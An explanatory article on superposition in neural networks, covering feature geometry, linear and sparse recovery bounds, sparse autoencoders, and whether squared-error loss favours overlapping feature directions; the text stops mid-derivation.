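# How loss functions shape feature geometry in superposition and sparse autoencoders

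## What does it mean for a network to store features in superposition?

In a neural network, superposition means storing several pieces of information along overlapping directions in a layer, in a way that lets a later step recover each one. A network processes its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a sequence of layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers called activations. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and a list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. With superposition, a layer can represent more properties of the input than it has neurons.

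Superposition matters to people who want to know what a trained network computes. If each neuron tracked one recognisable property, they could read the network one neuron at a time. Some neurons do, such as those for curves in image models. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated properties, and in large language models neurons that track a single property seem to be rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons in very small networks. When there are more properties than neurons, the network represents the properties as almost perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between them.

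Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from its target. The choice of loss affects whether feature directions overlap, and at what angles. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network had to compute more functions than it had hidden neurons. Earlier work had found no superposition in the computations of such a network trained on squared error, but training on the fourth powers of the errors appears to have produced it.

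### Features, directions and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value. For example, "the text is in French" is a feature with value 1 or 0. Researchers have not settled what should count as a feature inside a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit firmly to any. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features in advance. The experimenter generates a list of n numbers, treats each number as a feature, and trains a network with fewer than n dimensions to store the list.

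Write the feature values as $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$. A linear encoder stores them as

$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n .$$

Here h is the vector of m activations and W is an m × n matrix. When feature i is active, the layer adds column $w_i$, which is called the feature direction or embedding vector of feature i. If "in French" has direction $w_1$ and "mentions a dog" has direction $w_2$, a French text that mentions a dog gives $w_1 + w_2$. Only this last step of adding the directions has to be linear, and the network can use any amount of nonlinear computation beforehand to work out whether a text is French.

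The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks store high-level concepts in this additive way. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) lists exceptions, such as quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

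A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network gives each of n features a nonzero direction, and n is greater than m, some of those directions must overlap. How much the overlap matters depends on sparsity, meaning how few features are active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) illustrates this with colours. Suppose red, green and blue are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each mixture is their sum weighted by its colour values. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If a colour may contain at most two of the three, which rules out salmon and white, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture.

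In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) explains the same tradeoff by counting states. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ states. If $n$ on/off features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ states, so the layer can represent at most $m$ of them. But if most combinations never occur, the layer can use the states they would have needed to represent more features.

The number of features active at once is k. Some toy models fix k. In others, each feature is active independently with a small probability p, so k averages np. Elhage and colleagues used this second approach and drew the active values uniformly between 0 and 1.

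### Three codes for three features in two neurons

Take n = 3 and m = 2. The plainest option is a one-feature-per-neuron code:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 1 stores feature 1 exactly, neuron 2 stores feature 2 exactly, and feature 3 is lost. An input with only feature 3 active produces h = (0, 0), the same as an empty input. In general this code drops n − m features.

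A shared-neuron code drops nothing outright:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Features 1 and 2 now have the same direction. If neuron 1 has the value 1, one of the two was active, but we can't tell which from h. In a 2026 mathematical analysis of these codes on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil call this arrangement "one neuron per feature", which is easy to confuse with the previous code.

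A distributed code spreads features over several neurons and gives each neuron several features. The colour triangle is the smallest good example:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

All three columns have length 1, and the inner product of any two of them is −1/2. (Feature 1 happens to lie on the axis of neuron 1. Turn the whole triangle by ten degrees and it too involves both neurons, with no change in the angles.)

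The older literature also uses "distributed" for what Olah calls composition, which he distinguishes from superposition. A green square is distributed in this sense because two neurons represent it, one for green and one for square. Composition does not require any overlap between directions.

### A definition in two parts

Of the three codes only the triangle is a candidate for superposition, and a definition should explain why. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supply one with two conditions, which Shi and colleagues also adopt. A set of features is in superposition if:

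1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set;
2. a single decoder, meaning a function that takes h and returns estimates $\hat f_i$, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε.

They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains,

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

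and require $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. A perfect estimate scores 1. Always guessing the feature's average scores 0.

The one-feature-per-neuron code fails the overlap condition because all its inner products are zero. In the shared-neuron code, features 1 and 2 overlap as much as two directions can, but recovery fails. If each is on or off independently with the same probability, then when neuron 1 has the value 1, the best guess is one half for each feature, so $R^2 = 1/2$ however rare the features are. The triangle meets both conditions if its features are nonnegative and sparse enough. When one feature is active at value t, the inner product of h with each feature's direction is t for the active feature and −t/2 for the other two, so a decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers the input exactly. When all three features are equally active, however, h is zero and no decoder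 can recover their values.

Whether the recovery condition holds depends on which decoders we allow. Shi and colleagues work this out for two on/off features in a single dimension, with W = (1, −1), so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. One decoder estimates feature 1 as the positive part of h and feature 2 as the positive part of −h. It errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so it scores $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder scores 1/2 at every p. Prieto and colleagues call it linear superposition when a linear decoder suffices and non-linear superposition when, as here, it does not. With W = (1, 1) instead, the result is a shared-neuron code, from which even the best nonlinear decoder scores only 1/2.

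Linda and Phil use a looser definition. They count any arrangement as superposition if the directions are not all exactly perpendicular and no two are identical, whether or not a decoder can recover much. They chose this broad definition to show that squared error fails to favour superposition even when so many arrangements qualify.

### Why a polysemantic neuron proves little

Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, stored perfectly, one in each. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees:

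$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A French text without dogs gives activations of about (0.71, 0.71), and an English text about a dog gives (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 rises for both French and dogs, so anyone who examined it alone would label it polysemantic. But the inner product of the two columns is zero, so both features can be recovered exactly. The French feature is the sum of the two neurons' activations divided by √2, and the dog feature is neuron 2's activation minus neuron 1's, also divided by √2.

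Polysemanticity therefore depends on how features line up with the neuron axes, while superposition depends on the angles between features, which rotation doesn't change. Olah regards the rotated case as a trivial kind of distribution. In some layers, the axes aren't special. For example, one can rotate a word embedding and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network computes the same thing. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes the axes special, usually an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Superposition can occur in either kind of layer.

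A neuron can also come to represent several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which this happened by chance, because of the random initial weights.

### Reading the features back

The simplest decoder is a linear readout, which estimates feature i by a fixed weighted sum of the activations. With weights $v_i$, the estimate splits into two parts:

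$$v_i^\top h = \langle v_i, w_i\rangle f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle v_i, w_j\rangle f_j .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, or cross-talk, which is what the other active features contribute to the estimate of feature i. A tied readout uses the feature directions as weights, $v_i = w_i$. An untied readout can use any weights, so it can reduce the error without changing what the layer stores.

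Elhage and colleagues used a tied readout and added two things, a bias and a ReLU:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias b adds a constant to each estimate. For a feature that the layer has dropped, a positive bias can supply the feature's average value as a default guess.

A negative bias can remove small interference between features. For example, if five features are stored as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and only feature 1 is active, at value 1, the tied readout gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU alone would remove the negative values but leave the two false readings of 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes those too, leaving only feature 1, at 0.69. Scaling $W^\top W$ and b up by a factor of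 1/0.69 restores it to 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the same sequence of bias, ReLU and rescaling in general terms. The method fails when interference from several active features adds up, or when a true value is too small to survive the subtraction.

### Four losses

A network trained to reproduce n feature values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with outputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ will make errors if n exceeds m and the features vary independently. The losses in this literature differ in which errors they penalize most.

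Mean squared error (MSE, or L2 loss) and the L4 loss are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac1n\sum_i (z_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{L4} = \frac1n\sum_i (z_i - y_i)^4 .$$

Squared error and L4 loss both penalize an overshoot as much as an undershoot of the same size, but they differ in how they weigh one large error against many small ones. A single error of 1 and four errors of 1/2 have the same sum of squares, 1. The sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single error but only 1/4 for the four smaller ones, so L4 loss is lower when the same total squared error is spread across several small errors. Elhage and colleagues used a weighted squared error that multiplies each feature's term by an importance $I_i$, so that dropping some features raises the loss more than dropping others.

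Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any real number into a probability, and the loss is

$$\mathrm{BCE} = -\frac1n\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(z_i)) \,\big].$$

Here the loss depends heavily on the sign of an error. For an inactive feature, the loss (before averaging over features) is 0.69 at an output of 0, 2.13 at 2 and only 0.13 at −2, so interference that pushes the output down lowers the loss.

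Softmax cross-entropy assumes that exactly one feature, c, is active, and scores the probability that the outputs assign to it:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

This loss depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding 5 to every output leaves it unchanged, and it is small whenever the correct output is well above the rest, regardless of the exact values. Linda and Phil could apply it only at k = 1 because it requires a single correct answer.

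### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a real network's feature directions beforehand, so researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This second network takes the first network's activations h and computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$, a list much longer than m whose entries are called latents. It then reconstructs the activations as $\hat h = Dz + c$, where each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent and c is a constant offset. Training reduces the squared error between h and $\hat h$ while either penalizing active latents or capping their number. The average number of latents active on an input is called the L0. Researchers hope that each decoder direction matches one feature direction of the original network, but low reconstruction error does not guarantee this. The SAE's encoder, the step from h to z, tries to recover feature values from h, which is the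 decoder's role in the theory of superposition.

### The conflict over squared error

Most of these experiments use squared error by default, and two prominent results about it seem to contradict each other. Elhage and colleagues minimised it in 2022 and found that their small ReLU networks stored sparse features in superposition. Linda and Phil concluded in 2026 that squared error gives a network no incentive to do so, and they argue that the 2022 model had a different effective loss. The 2022 networks had a tied readout, a bias and a ReLU on the output, whereas Linda and Phil trained linear networks with an untied readout and no bias, on inputs with exactly k features switched on. Finding out which of these differences explains the conflicting results requires knowing how much a linear readout can recover from overlapping directions.

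## How accurately can a linear readout recover overlapping features?

When features outnumber dimensions and vary independently, no fixed set of weighted sums of the activations can recover them all exactly. The error depends on the feature directions and the readout weights, and it can be small on a typical input but large on the worst one.

A real layer also contains activity that none of the n features accounts for. Shi and colleagues include it as a residual ξ, so that h = Wf + ξ. The estimate of feature i is then the sum of the signal $\langle v_i, w_i\rangle f_i$, the cross-talk from other active features, and a residual term $v_i^\top \xi$.

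The gain of the readout is $\langle v_i, w_i\rangle$. At gain 1, a feature with value 0.7 adds 0.7 to its own estimate, and at gain 0.5 it adds 0.35. If V is the matrix with columns $v_i$, then $M = V^\top W$ has the gains on its diagonal and the cross-talk weights everywhere else. Perfect recovery would require M to be the n × n identity matrix, I, which has rank n. But M has rank at most m, because h has only m entries. All the limits on average error below come from this difference in rank.

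To turn M into an error, suppose that the features have mean zero and equal variance σ², and that they are uncorrelated with one another and with the residual. (A constant offset in the readout takes care of nonzero means.) The expected squared error, summed over features, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|V^\top h - f\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|M - I\|_F^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|V^\top \xi\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

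### The least possible overlap

If the readout is tied (V = W), the feature directions have length 1, and there is no residual, then M is $W^\top W$, the matrix of inner products between feature directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so the error is σ² times the total squared overlap between different features.

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ give a lower limit on this total. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n, and at most m of them are nonzero. When m numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal to n/m, and it is then n²/m. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix, and the diagonal contributes n to that sum. Subtracting it gives

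$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n \;=\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m},$$

with each pair of features counted twice. A code reaches the limit exactly when the m eigenvalues are equal, or equivalently when $WW^\top = (n/m)I$. This is the condition for a tight frame, a set of directions that covers all m dimensions evenly.

There are n(n − 1) terms in the sum, and the largest is at least as big as their average. Some pair of features must therefore satisfy

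$$|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} ,$$

which is the Welch bound. When n is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/√m. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, that is an overlap of only 0.01, however many features there are.

For any five directions in a plane, the squared overlaps total at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon, with directions 72 degrees apart, reaches this minimum. Each direction's inner products with the other four are 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice, and their squares add up to 1.5, so the total for five features is 7.5 and the pentagon is a tight frame. The Welch bound for the worst pair is √(3/8), or about 0.61, but the pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81 in absolute value. No other arrangement does better, because five lines through a point in a plane always include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is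 0.81. Three directions at 120 degrees do reach the Welch bound, because all their overlaps have the same size, 1/2.

### Tied and untied readouts

With the tied readout, the pentagon's five features have a total squared error of 7.5σ². Ignoring the layer and guessing each feature's average would give only 5σ². The tied readout does worse because it estimates each feature at full gain, which also lets in all the cross-talk from the other features.

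An untied readout can choose its weights freely, but M still has rank at most m. There are therefore n − m mutually perpendicular unit vectors u of feature values for which Mu = 0, meaning that the readout returns zero for a combination of features that was really there. Each of these vectors contributes at least 1 to $\|M-I\|_F^2$, so for every choice of W and V,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|V^\top h - f\|^2 \;\ge\; \sigma^2 (n-m).$$

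The weights $V = (WW^\top)^{-1}W$ reach this limit for any W with m linearly independent rows. With these weights, M is the projection onto the span of those rows, so the readout preserves m dimensions of the feature values and loses the other n − m.

At a tight frame, $WW^\top$ is n/m times the identity, so these optimal weights reduce to V = (m/n)W. The best untied readout then differs from the tied one only in scaling the estimates down by a gain of m/n. For the pentagon, this gain is 0.4 and lowers the error from 7.5σ² to 3σ². Shi and colleagues derive the general result that the error at a tight frame falls from σ²n(n − m)/m to σ²(n − m), a ratio of n/m. (One line of their survey omits a factor of n from the tied error, but their bound and their ratio both require it.) Scaling down also reduces the effect of noise. If the residual adds independent noise of variance τ² to each neuron,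 the pentagon's total error from this noise is 5τ² with the tied readout and 0.8τ² with the scaled one.

These figures hold for tight frames when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Other codes have different ratios, and correlated features can be easier to recover. For example, if the feature values vary only within an m-dimensional subspace, a suitable W and V recover them exactly.

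### Leverage

Scaling the estimates down lowers the squared error without making any feature easier to tell from its neighbours, because signal and cross-talk shrink together. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, illustrate this with the 120-degree triangle. If its three readouts have gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, the largest cross-talk weight is 1/20, apparently below the Welch bound of 1/2. Rescaling each readout to gain 1 raises the largest weight to 1/2, exactly the bound. They therefore rescale every readout to gain 1 before measuring cross-talk, so that they can compare codes fairly.

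With unit gains, the limit on total overlap extends to untied readouts. The diagonal entries of M add up to n. This sum can't exceed the sum of M's singular values, at most m of which are nonzero, and that sum is in turn at most $\sqrt m\,\|M\|_F$. So $n^2 \le m\|M\|_F^2$, and subtracting the diagonal gives

$$\sum_{i \ne j} M_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m},$$

the same number as for tied readouts of unit-length directions. Borobia and colleagues call the average of this minimum over all n(n − 1) terms the rank–trace floor.

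A particular code may not be able to reach the floor with any readout. To find the best it can do, fix feature i and look for the weights v that minimise cross-talk at unit gain:

$$\min_v \sum_{j\neq i} (v^\top w_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top w_i = 1 .$$

Write $S = WW^\top$. The sum over all features, including i, is $v^\top S v$, so the cross-talk is $v^\top S v - 1$. Minimising a quadratic under one linear constraint gives weights proportional to $S^{-1}w_i$, and the constraint fixes their scale:

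$$v = \frac{S^{-1}w_i}{h_i}, \qquad h_i = w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i .$$

The minimum cross-talk for feature i is then $1/h_i - 1$. Borobia and colleagues don't claim this step is new. Signal engineers have used the same formula since 1969 to pick out one source with an array of sensors.

The leverage of feature i, $h_i$, lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all n features add up to m, so each one measures that feature's share of the layer's dimensions. Under the best untied readout of uncorrelated features with equal variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error on feature i is $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, so the recovery score $R_i^2$ equals the leverage. Two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension share it equally, which is why the best linear decoder scored 1/2 for them.

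Adding up the cross-talk over all features gives $\sum_i 1/h_i - n$. With the sum of the leverages fixed at m, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when every leverage equals the average, c = m/n, and it is then n²/m. The total is then n(n − m)/m, which is the floor. For any other leverages, the excess over the floor is

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{h_i} - \frac{n^2}{m} \;=\; \sum_{i} \frac{(h_i-c)^2}{c^2 h_i} .$$

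Expanding the square on the right gives three sums, n²/m, −2n²/m and $\sum_i 1/h_i$, which add up to the left-hand side. So the excess cross-talk measures how unevenly the code divides its dimensions among features. Features with very little leverage contribute the most because $h_i$ appears in the denominator.

All three codes for three features in two neurons have the same best untied squared error, n − m = 1, in units of σ².

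| Code | Leverages | Least squared error | Least total cross-talk at unit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed (triangle) | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1 | 1.5, the floor |
| Shared-neuron | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One-feature-per-neuron | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | none exists, since feature 3 has no signal |

Leverage depends on the lengths of the feature directions as well as their angles, so Borobia and colleagues scale all directions to length 1 before comparing codes. Shortening only one direction lowers that feature's leverage, but stretching or skewing the whole hidden space doesn't change any feature's leverage, because an untied readout can undo it.

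### Why a random code almost reaches the floor

A total close to the floor does not show that training found an efficient arrangement, because random directions come almost as close. Every column of a random code has the same distribution, so each feature's expected leverage is m/n. The actual leverages also stay near that value, because $h_i$ combines contributions from m perpendicular axes. A random direction has a squared component of about 1/m along each axis, so the fluctuations average out as m grows.

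For random codes with twice as many features as dimensions, Borobia and colleagues measured the ratio of the least possible cross-talk to the floor:

| Features n | Dimensions m | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.0187 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.0099 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.0049 |
| 800 | 400 | 1.0025 |

The excess is close to 1/m in every row. A trained code with a ratio of 1.01 may therefore arrange features no better than a random one, so the ratio is informative only when compared with that of a random code of the same shape. Borobia and colleagues make this comparison for released sparse autoencoder dictionaries and for small networks trained with different losses.

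Cross-talk depends on the readout as well as the code. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so a tied readout of a random code with n features has a total cross-talk of about n(n − 1)/m. For 100 features in 50 dimensions, this is 1.98 times the floor, while the best readout of the same code reaches 1.0187 times the floor. Borobia and colleagues therefore split the ratio into two factors. The first compares the code's best readout with the floor, and the second compares the actual readout with the best one. A ratio computed with optimal weights measures only the first factor.

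A code can reach the floor exactly and still be useless for recovering individual features. Suppose n is a multiple of m and a shared-neuron code stores n/m features along the same direction in each neuron. Every leverage is m/n, so the total cross-talk is at the floor, but no decoder, even a nonlinear one, can tell apart two features that share a neuron. This is possible because the floor constrains only the sum of squared overlaps, which can be the same for a few complete overlaps as for many slight ones.

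### Average error and worst-case error

Borobia and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a linear readout depends on the features only through their means, variances and correlations. Sparsity therefore affects the error only through these quantities. Making uncorrelated features rarer lowers their variance and the cross-talk in the same proportion, so the recovery score stays the same.

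This can make a linear readout look worse than it is. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 on/off features along random directions, and five of them are active at once. The average leverage is 0.1, so the best linear readout explains about a tenth of a typical feature's variance. But the tied readout's cross-talk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(5/1000), or about 0.07. A threshold at one half is about seven standard deviations away, so it almost never makes a mistake. The readout explains little variance because each feature is off 99.95% of the time, which makes the feature's variance only 0.0005, a tenth of the cross-talk variance.

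A linear readout with a threshold can still fail on the worst inputs. In a random code of this size, the five features that overlap most with a given inactive feature add about 0.55 to its estimate when all five are active, so a threshold at one half wrongly marks it as active. Whether such inputs matter depends on the data, but a guarantee for every input has to cover them.

### How wide a layer does one linear map need?

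Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions are necessary for such a guarantee. They looked for the smallest m for which some encoder W and some readout V satisfy

$$|(V^\top W f)_i - f_i| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every feature } i$$

and for every f with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. For a fixed tolerance ε, and up to constant factors, the answer lies between

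$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k^2 \log n .$$

The required width grows almost quadratically with the number of active features, k, but only logarithmically with the total number, n. At fixed k, the number of features a layer can store this way therefore grows exponentially with its width. The lower bound, as Shi and colleagues state it, holds when ε is a constant below 1/2, k is at least 2 and grows no faster than log n, and n is large.

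The upper bound on the width m comes from a random code with a tied readout. Each entry of W is ±1/√m, chosen at random. If m is a large enough multiple of log n/μ², then with high probability no two columns have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value. With at most k active features, the cross-talk on any estimate is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k brings it below ε, with m proportional to k² log n/ε².

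The Welch bound shows that this argument can't do much better. Once n is at least 2m, some pair of features overlaps by at least 1/√(2m), so kμ ≤ ε requires m to be at least k²/(2ε²). But this limit applies only to this method of proof. An untied readout needs each feature's readout weights to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions themselves don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

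Garg and colleagues show how much these two requirements can differ. They start with a set of nearly perpendicular directions and add one long vector a to each to get the feature directions. To get the readout weights, they instead add another long vector b, which is nearly perpendicular to a and to the original set. The feature directions are then almost parallel to one another, as are the readouts, but the products between one feature's readout and another's direction remain small, so the readout still works. The construction requires long vectors because if all directions and readouts have lengths near 1 and the error is small, each readout has to line up with its own feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

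A lower bound that covers untied readouts therefore has to work with $M = V^\top W$, whose diagonal gains must be near 1 and whose rank is at most m. A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, any group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair with a cross-talk weight above ε/k in size. Garg and colleagues draw a graph that links every such pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph must have many links if every large group contains one, so some feature receives cross-talk weights above ε/k in size from at least 2k others. At least k of these weights have the same sign. An input that activates the corresponding k features, but not the feature that receives them, produces an error above ε.

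Inputs built this way are rare if the directions are random. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features before drawing the directions at random. A tied readout then succeeds with high probability at a width proportional to k log n. This smaller width is enough because the cross-talk partly cancels. Each active feature contributes cross-talk of about 1/√m with a random sign, so k contributions typically add up to about √(k/m), whereas they would add up to about k/√m if they all had the same sign.

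The difference is large in practice. For a million features with ten active and a tolerance of 0.25, the proof by Garg and colleagues guarantees that a suitable code exists at a width of about 88,000. Vompa's bound gives about 6,100 for a 99% chance of success on a given set of active features, if there is no residual noise. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. Noise uses up part of the tolerance, and for a fixed tolerance, the noise per neuron that Vompa's bound allows shrinks like 1/√(log n).

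Vompa also simulated random codes with 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. When failures were rare, a version of the calculation that treats cross-talk as normally distributed came close to the observed failure rates. However, the theorem assumes that directions are uniformly random and independent of the feature values, and a trained network may not satisfy either assumption.

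### What sparse optimisation can do instead

A decoder that isn't limited to one fixed set of weights can exploit sparsity on every input. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of weighted sums. Its best-known decoder, basis pursuit, searches through all feature values that could have produced h and returns those with the smallest sum of absolute values:

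$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f'} \sum_i |f'_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad W f' = h .$$

Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed in 2006 that, with some encoders, this exactly recovers every f with at most k nonzero values at a width proportional to k log(n/k). Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff proved in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) that linear encoders can't improve on this rate when they have to approximate arbitrary vectors well, even if the encoder is random and only has to succeed with constant probability on each vector. A nonlinear encoder can use fewer numbers by storing the k largest values and their positions.

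The guarantee for basis pursuit requires W to have the restricted isometry property, which means that W roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Sparse here means having at most 2k nonzero entries, because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k places. If W roughly preserves the length of that difference, two different inputs can't produce the same h. Suitable random matrices have this property, but well-spread directions alone don't ensure it. The 120-degree triangle spreads three directions as far apart as possible, yet $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$, so the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same h if values can be negative.

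| Decoder | Guarantee | Sufficient width, up to constants | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Error below ε on every input with k active features | k² log n | Values between −1 and 1; W and V designed together |
| One linear map, random directions (Vompa) | Error below ε with high probability, for active features chosen in advance | k log n | Uniformly random directions, independent of bounded values; limited noise |
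| Sparse optimisation (Candès, Tao, Donoho and others) | Exact recovery of every input with k active features | k log(n/k) | Restricted isometry; no noise; a new optimisation for each input |

One step of a neural network applies weights, a bias and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, which puts it somewhere between a linear map and an optimiser. Garg and colleagues show that, for on/off features, the nearly quadratic lower bound still applies to this step when k is below √n. If a ReLU unit is positive exactly when its feature is active, then its weighted sum before the ReLU exceeds some threshold exactly when the feature is active, so the linear readout must already separate active from inactive cases.

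This result is about classifying every allowed input correctly. The average squared error can behave differently. For example, a ReLU recovered the two rare features stored in opposite directions far better than any linear readout could.

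## Does mean squared error favour overlapping directions or one feature per neuron?

In the simplest linear network, mean squared error favours neither. The lowest possible error is the same whether the network gives all n features overlapping directions or gives m of them a neuron each and drops the rest. Linda and Phil argued for this in July 2026. They calculated the loss of a few codes, found no advantage for superposition, and suspected that almost every code has the same loss.

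Overlapping directions and one feature per neuron give exactly the same mean squared error when one feature is active at a time and the readout has no bias. Other settings break this tie, but not in favour of evenly spread directions such as the triangle.

### One bottleneck and a linear readout

Linda and Phil consider a network whose last hidden layer has m neurons. A linear readout turns the neurons' activations into estimates of n on/off features. Exactly k features are active on each input, and every set of k is equally likely. The earlier layers can be arbitrarily powerful, so the hidden activations can be any function of the features. Only the layer's width and the linearity of the readout limit how accurate the estimates can be.

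The network's task is to copy its input. Linda and Phil chose this task because it is the easiest. A network that has to work out the features from something else can't represent them any better than one that receives them directly, at least if the features are equally common in both tasks.

Let L be the squared error summed over the n features and averaged over inputs. It is n times the MSE, so both have the same minima.

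In the one-feature-per-neuron code, the network estimates each of the n − m dropped features as 0. Each of them is active with probability k/n and then costs 1, so

$$L = \frac{k(n-m)}{n}.$$

In the shared-neuron code, each neuron serves n/m features. Suppose an active neuron gives each of its features the estimate a. The feature that is really active contributes (1 − a)² to the error, and the other n/m − 1 features contribute a² each. If the k active features all use different neurons, then

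$$L = k\Big[(1-a)^2 + \Big(\frac nm - 1\Big)a^2\Big].$$

The best choice is a = m/n, and it gives k(n − m)/n again.

For the distributed code, Linda and Phil gave each feature a random direction of length 1 and used a tied readout, multiplied by one gain a for all features. The squared inner product of two random directions averages 1/m, so each active feature adds a²/m to the expected error on each of the other n − 1 features:

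$$L = k\Big[(1-a)^2 + \frac{n-1}{m}\,a^2\Big].$$

The random code's loss is lowest at a = m/(n + m − 1), where L = k(n − 1)/(n + m − 1). For any m above 1, this is higher than the loss of the other two codes. With 100 features, 50 neurons and one active feature, the random code has a loss of 99/149, or about 0.66, while the other two have a loss of 1/2.

Linda and Phil acknowledge several limitations of this comparison. The shared-neuron calculation assumes that n/m is large or a whole number, although Linda worked out the uneven case separately and got the same loss. For k above 1, the formulas slightly overstate the losses of the one-feature-per-neuron and shared-neuron codes, so correcting this would strengthen the case against superposition. They did not consider inputs with fewer than k active features, and they used random directions in place of the best possible superposition.

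That last assumption is wrong for small networks, as they found by trying symmetrical codes at k = 1. For the 120-degree triangle, a readout with gain a estimates the active feature as a and the other two as −a/2, so the loss is (1 − a)² + a²/2. Its minimum is 1/3, at a = 2/3, which equals the loss of the one-feature-per-neuron code. Random directions would give 1/2. The four corners of a tetrahedron, which store four features in three dimensions, have inner products of −1/3. Their loss is (1 − a)² + a²/3, with a minimum of 1/4 at a = 3/4, so the best superposition again only matches the one-feature-per-neuron code.

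### Why every full-rank embedding ties

Linda and Phil expected this to hold for every embedding that uses all m dimensions, if the readout is optimal for each feature. Their only proof was written by Opus, an Anthropic language model, and they hadn't checked it closely enough to trust it. A short argument from the rank limit on linear readouts settles the question.

With one active feature there are only n possible inputs, and they are the columns $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the identity matrix. The network turns input $e_i$ into $Me_i$, where $M = V^\top W$ as before. Averaging over the inputs gives

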